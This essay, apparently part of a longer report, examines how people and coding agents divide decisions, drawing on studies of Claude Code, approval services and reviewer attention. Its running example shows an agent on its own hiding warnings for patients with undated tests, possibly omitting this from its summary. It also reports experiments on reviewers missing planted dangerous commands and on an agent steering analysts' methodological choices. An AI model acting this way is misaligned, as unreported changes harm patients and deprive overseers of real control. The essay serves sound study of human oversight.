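| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The developer asks for the test's date beside the warning | Developer |
| Plan | The agent proposes the date of the laboratory's report; the developer wants the day the patient gave blood | Developer |
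| Code | The agent picks the files to change and writes the code | Agent |
| Unexpected gap | Some old results have no date, so the agent hides the warning for those patients | Agent |
| Tests | The agent chooses what to test, runs the tests and fixes two failures | Agent |
| Review | The developer reads the agent's summary and skims the code | Developer, as far as he notices what changed |
| Release | The developer approves the update | Developer |

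The developer set the goal, corrected the plan and could have refused the release. But the agent made the decision that matters most to patients, which was to hide the undated warnings. If the summary left this out, the developer may have released the update without knowing that those warnings were hidden.

People and agents divide decisions in a similar way in real coding sessions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. In a typical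 session, the person gave about four instructions, and the agent took around 10 actions in response to each.

If the developer's task contained 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, these shares would give him 15 of the 50. This count is a poor measure of authority because it gives the choice of a goal the same weight as the choice of a file name. Planning and execution decisions also overlap. For example, hiding a warning looks like a coding detail but changes what the software does for patients.

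People can leave the details to an agent and still control the result. Each instruction from people who seemed expert in their task led to about 12 agent actions, compared with five for novices. Sessions also succeeded more often when the person knew the subject, with a model's ratings of the transcripts showing success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions and 28% to 33% of sessions at intermediate level or above. The model rated expertise from the same transcripts, so a smooth session may have made the person look more expert. Still, it is plausible that someone who can say exactly what they want, and what to check, can safely leave more of the work to the agent.

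### Four choices about involving people

Cheng and Cheng argue that AI-in-the-loop systems turn into human-in-the-loop systems as agents gain the power to act. The AI then makes most routine decisions, and people step in only for risky, uncertain or ambiguous cases or where a policy requires it.

This describes the middle of the developer's task well, but he still controlled the beginning and the end. His task fits the nested arrangement that Natarajan and colleagues describe, but agents make the automated part bigger. If he had written the code himself, he would have come across the undated results and had to decide what to do about them.

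Cheng and Cheng want companies to stop writing separate approval rules into every application. Instead, agents would send their requests to a shared service, with the proposed action, the relevant facts and the criteria for approving it. The service would either answer automatically or find a person to answer, and the agent would wait for the result. A company that sets up such a service has four choices to make:

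- When to involve a person. Possible triggers include a large financial impact, low confidence, an unfamiliar kind of case and a legal requirement.
- Whom to involve. The service looks up who holds the relevant role, such as the manager responsible for a payment. The undated blood tests should go to a physician, since the developer may not know how much an old result matters.
- In what role. The person may approve or reject an action, supply information or a correction, or only monitor. A physician who can say what should happen to undated results has more influence than one who can only accept or reject the agent's solution.
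- Through which channel. An urgent request might go out as a text message and a less urgent one by email or on a dashboard.

The first choice is the hardest. An agent that does not classify hiding a few warnings as unusual will not report low confidence, just as the spam filter never passed on the fake invoice. A trigger based on what the action affects would work better. For example, the hospital could require a physician's answer before any change to which patients get a warning, whatever confidence the agent reports.

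The channel also affects how much the person can check. A text message has no room for the code or the list of affected patients, so a physician who answers on her phone has to rely on a summary, which the agent may have written.

Cheng and Cheng's service also records whether a person or an automatic process made each decision. The record would help an investigator, because without it a hospital could describe an automatic approval as human review. However, they report no trial of the design, so there is no evidence yet that it leads to better decisions.

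### What a long run of approvals proves

Cheng and Cheng suggest using people's answers to adjust the triggers over time. If people repeatedly approve similar actions, the service might safely start to approve them automatically. Frequent overrides would suggest that the agent needs tighter limits. Automatic approval would save people's time for harder cases, but repeated approvals don't prove that the agent is reliable, because an inattentive reviewer would approve its mistakes too.

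Suppose people have approved 200 similar requests in a row. If they would have caught every harmful request, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1.5% of such requests are harmful. If they catch only 13.6% of harmful requests, that upper limit rises to about 11%.

The figure of 13.6% comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent in a test environment. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect. Only 143 testers refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. At a 5% catch rate, the 200 approvals would rule out only harm rates above about 30%. A longer record of approvals can therefore be weaker evidence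 than it seems, because people pay less attention as it grows.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. Anthropic also published the experiment to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. But its figures from ordinary use, where users approve 97% of permission requests, suggest a similar problem. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone does not show that people are careless, but the company thinks many users approve requests without reading them.

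The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which suggests that approval rates depend heavily on what people have to approve. People may find a plan easier to judge because it concerns what they want, while judging a command often means interrupting their work to answer a technical question. Rejecting a plan may also be a normal way of asking for changes, so the gap does not measure attention alone.

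Before automating an approval, a company therefore needs evidence other than past approvals, such as the share of planted mistakes that its reviewers catch. It also has to decide which actions count as similar, because software may handle deleting a temporary file and deleting a patient's record in much the same way.

Once the service approves a kind of action automatically, the company can no longer tell from people's answers whether that action is still safe. It could keep sending a small share of these cases to a person, as Mou and colleagues suggest for deferral.

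### From approving to supervising

With experience, people move from approving each action towards watching the agent and stepping in. Among Claude Code users, Anthropic found that those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. (A turn is the agent's work between one instruction and its next stop.)

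Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check actions beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. Control engineers would say the experienced users have moved from in the loop to on the loop. The explanation is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more corrections. People who stay for 750 sessions probably also differ from those who give up after ten.

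People also interrupt agents for mixed reasons. In 32% of interruptions they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 5% they changed the requirements. But 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the person had enough help to continue alone. A rising rate of interruptions is therefore weak evidence of better supervision.

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected about 6,000 coding sessions from real users and found that only 44% of the code written by agents survived. People may therefore exercise much of their control by changing or discarding what the agent has produced. This works for code that hasn't been released, but not for an email that has already been sent.

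By choosing when to ask, agents also influence what people get to decide. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while 11% of stops were to request approval or confirmation. The developer could have decided what to do about the undated blood tests if the agent had stopped to ask, but it treated the missing dates as a detail.

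People are less often involved in individual actions when the task is complex. Anthropic examined actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes misclassified those with no human involvement as having some.

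### Do people lead, or only seem to?

A large study of ordinary chats is more reassuring. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. A model classified each one on a five-level scale from the AI acting alone to complete human control. It classified 72% as led by a person with the AI assisting, and placed 18.2% in the two levels where the AI does most or all of the work. The share in those two levels was much larger for some tasks, reaching 58.7% of conversations about making presentations.

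People also seemed more careful when more was at stake. They used the AI's output unchanged in 21% of conversations about private, easily reversible tasks, compared with 13% of conversations about high-stakes ones. Diyi Yang, who led the study, said in Stanford HAI's *Humans and AI Engage in Meaningful Collaborations* that the vast majority of users do not treat AI as a "free lunch".

The results show little about agents because the study excluded Claude Code and similar products. In a chat, the AI mostly answers one message at a time, so we would expect the person to lead.

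The categories are also hard to check because nobody on the team could read the conversations. The researchers tested each classification question on ten public conversations and rewrote it until the model's answers matched theirs on those same ten. Anthropic, which supplied the data for this study and two others, reports that some questions that worked on public conversations produced misleading categories on Anthropic's own conversations.

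An experiment gives a further reason for caution. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by having 50 professional analysts use Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for farmers. Turner's commentary, *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), explains that the farming cooperative in the trial was fictional.

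The analysts had to make four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs. For each decision, a coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts then recommended that the cooperative either extend or end the programme.

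On the four decisions about method, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, so they would have matched it 50% of the time by chance. The opposite flip would therefore have changed their choice in at least 72% of cases. The agent's preference also made them 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a position they had already taken.

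The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was less clear. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to choose a recommendation when the agent favoured it, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent may also have influenced the recommendation through the earlier decisions. The methods it had favoured were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdagdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

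More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned it in any answer. Someone who read only their reports would not have known how much the agent had contributed.

This differs from automation bias, because the agent's options were not wrong. An analyst who sees two equally good methods loses little by taking the one the agent suggests. The trial involved only 50 people and a single invented case. But companies hire experts partly for their judgement when the evidence leaves room for choice, and here a coin flip usually settled that choice. If thousands of analysts use the same agent, its suggestions could push all their reports in the same direction.

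The trial also shows why the Stanford study's 72% figure cannot establish who decides. The analysts chose the methods and wrote the recommendation, so a model reading their sessions might well have classified them as leading. Turner suggests telling the agent to state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. The trial did not test this, but it would at least show people that they have a decision to make.

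### Fewer decisions, in better places

Studies of coding agents give companies good reason to ask people for fewer approvals. Anthropic argues that a rule requiring approval of every action would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. It would rather focus on whether people can monitor the agent effectively and intervene when it matters.

In the experiment with paid testers, the company's automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). The testers, who reviewed a stream of routine requests, refused only six that the check would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 (89.6%).

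Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users were not randomly assigned to either method, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. The company began making the automatic check the default for many customers in August 2026. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

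Willison (2026), commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constantly asking people to click "OK" will not keep them safe. But he notes that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This lets a person exercise authority once, before the work starts, without relying on anyone's attention later.

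None of this justifies removing people from consequential decisions. The experiment hid one dangerous request among many routine ones, and reviewing an occasional request with the relevant facts and enough time is a very different task. Even Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A hospital also needs someone to answer for such changes, and that person should have had a real chance to stop them.

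Consequential decisions may be rare enough for people to give them proper attention. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by other companies' agents, only 0.8% seemed irreversible. At that rate, if only irreversible actions needed approval, a person would have to approve about one action in every three coding sessions of 40 actions each. But nearly half the sample was software work, which is easier to test and undo than much other work. The share of irreversible actions could rise as agents take on more work in finance or medicine.

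How much approval an organisation needs also depends on its other safeguards. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including defence, banking and aviation. One described generative AI as "a genius junior engineer" who needs constant validation. The researchers propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that an agent's authority should match the checks around it, including testing, records of its actions and human oversight, because too much authority creates risk and too little causes needless friction. They reject the idea that every organisation should progress towards more autonomy.

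Some actions need approval even if they can be reversed. The developer can restore the hidden warnings in a minute, but a patient may already have received the wrong prescription. The release request should therefore show how the update affects patients as well as what it changes in the code. A physician could then judge whether it is acceptable that, for example, 300 patients with undated blood tests would no longer get a warning.
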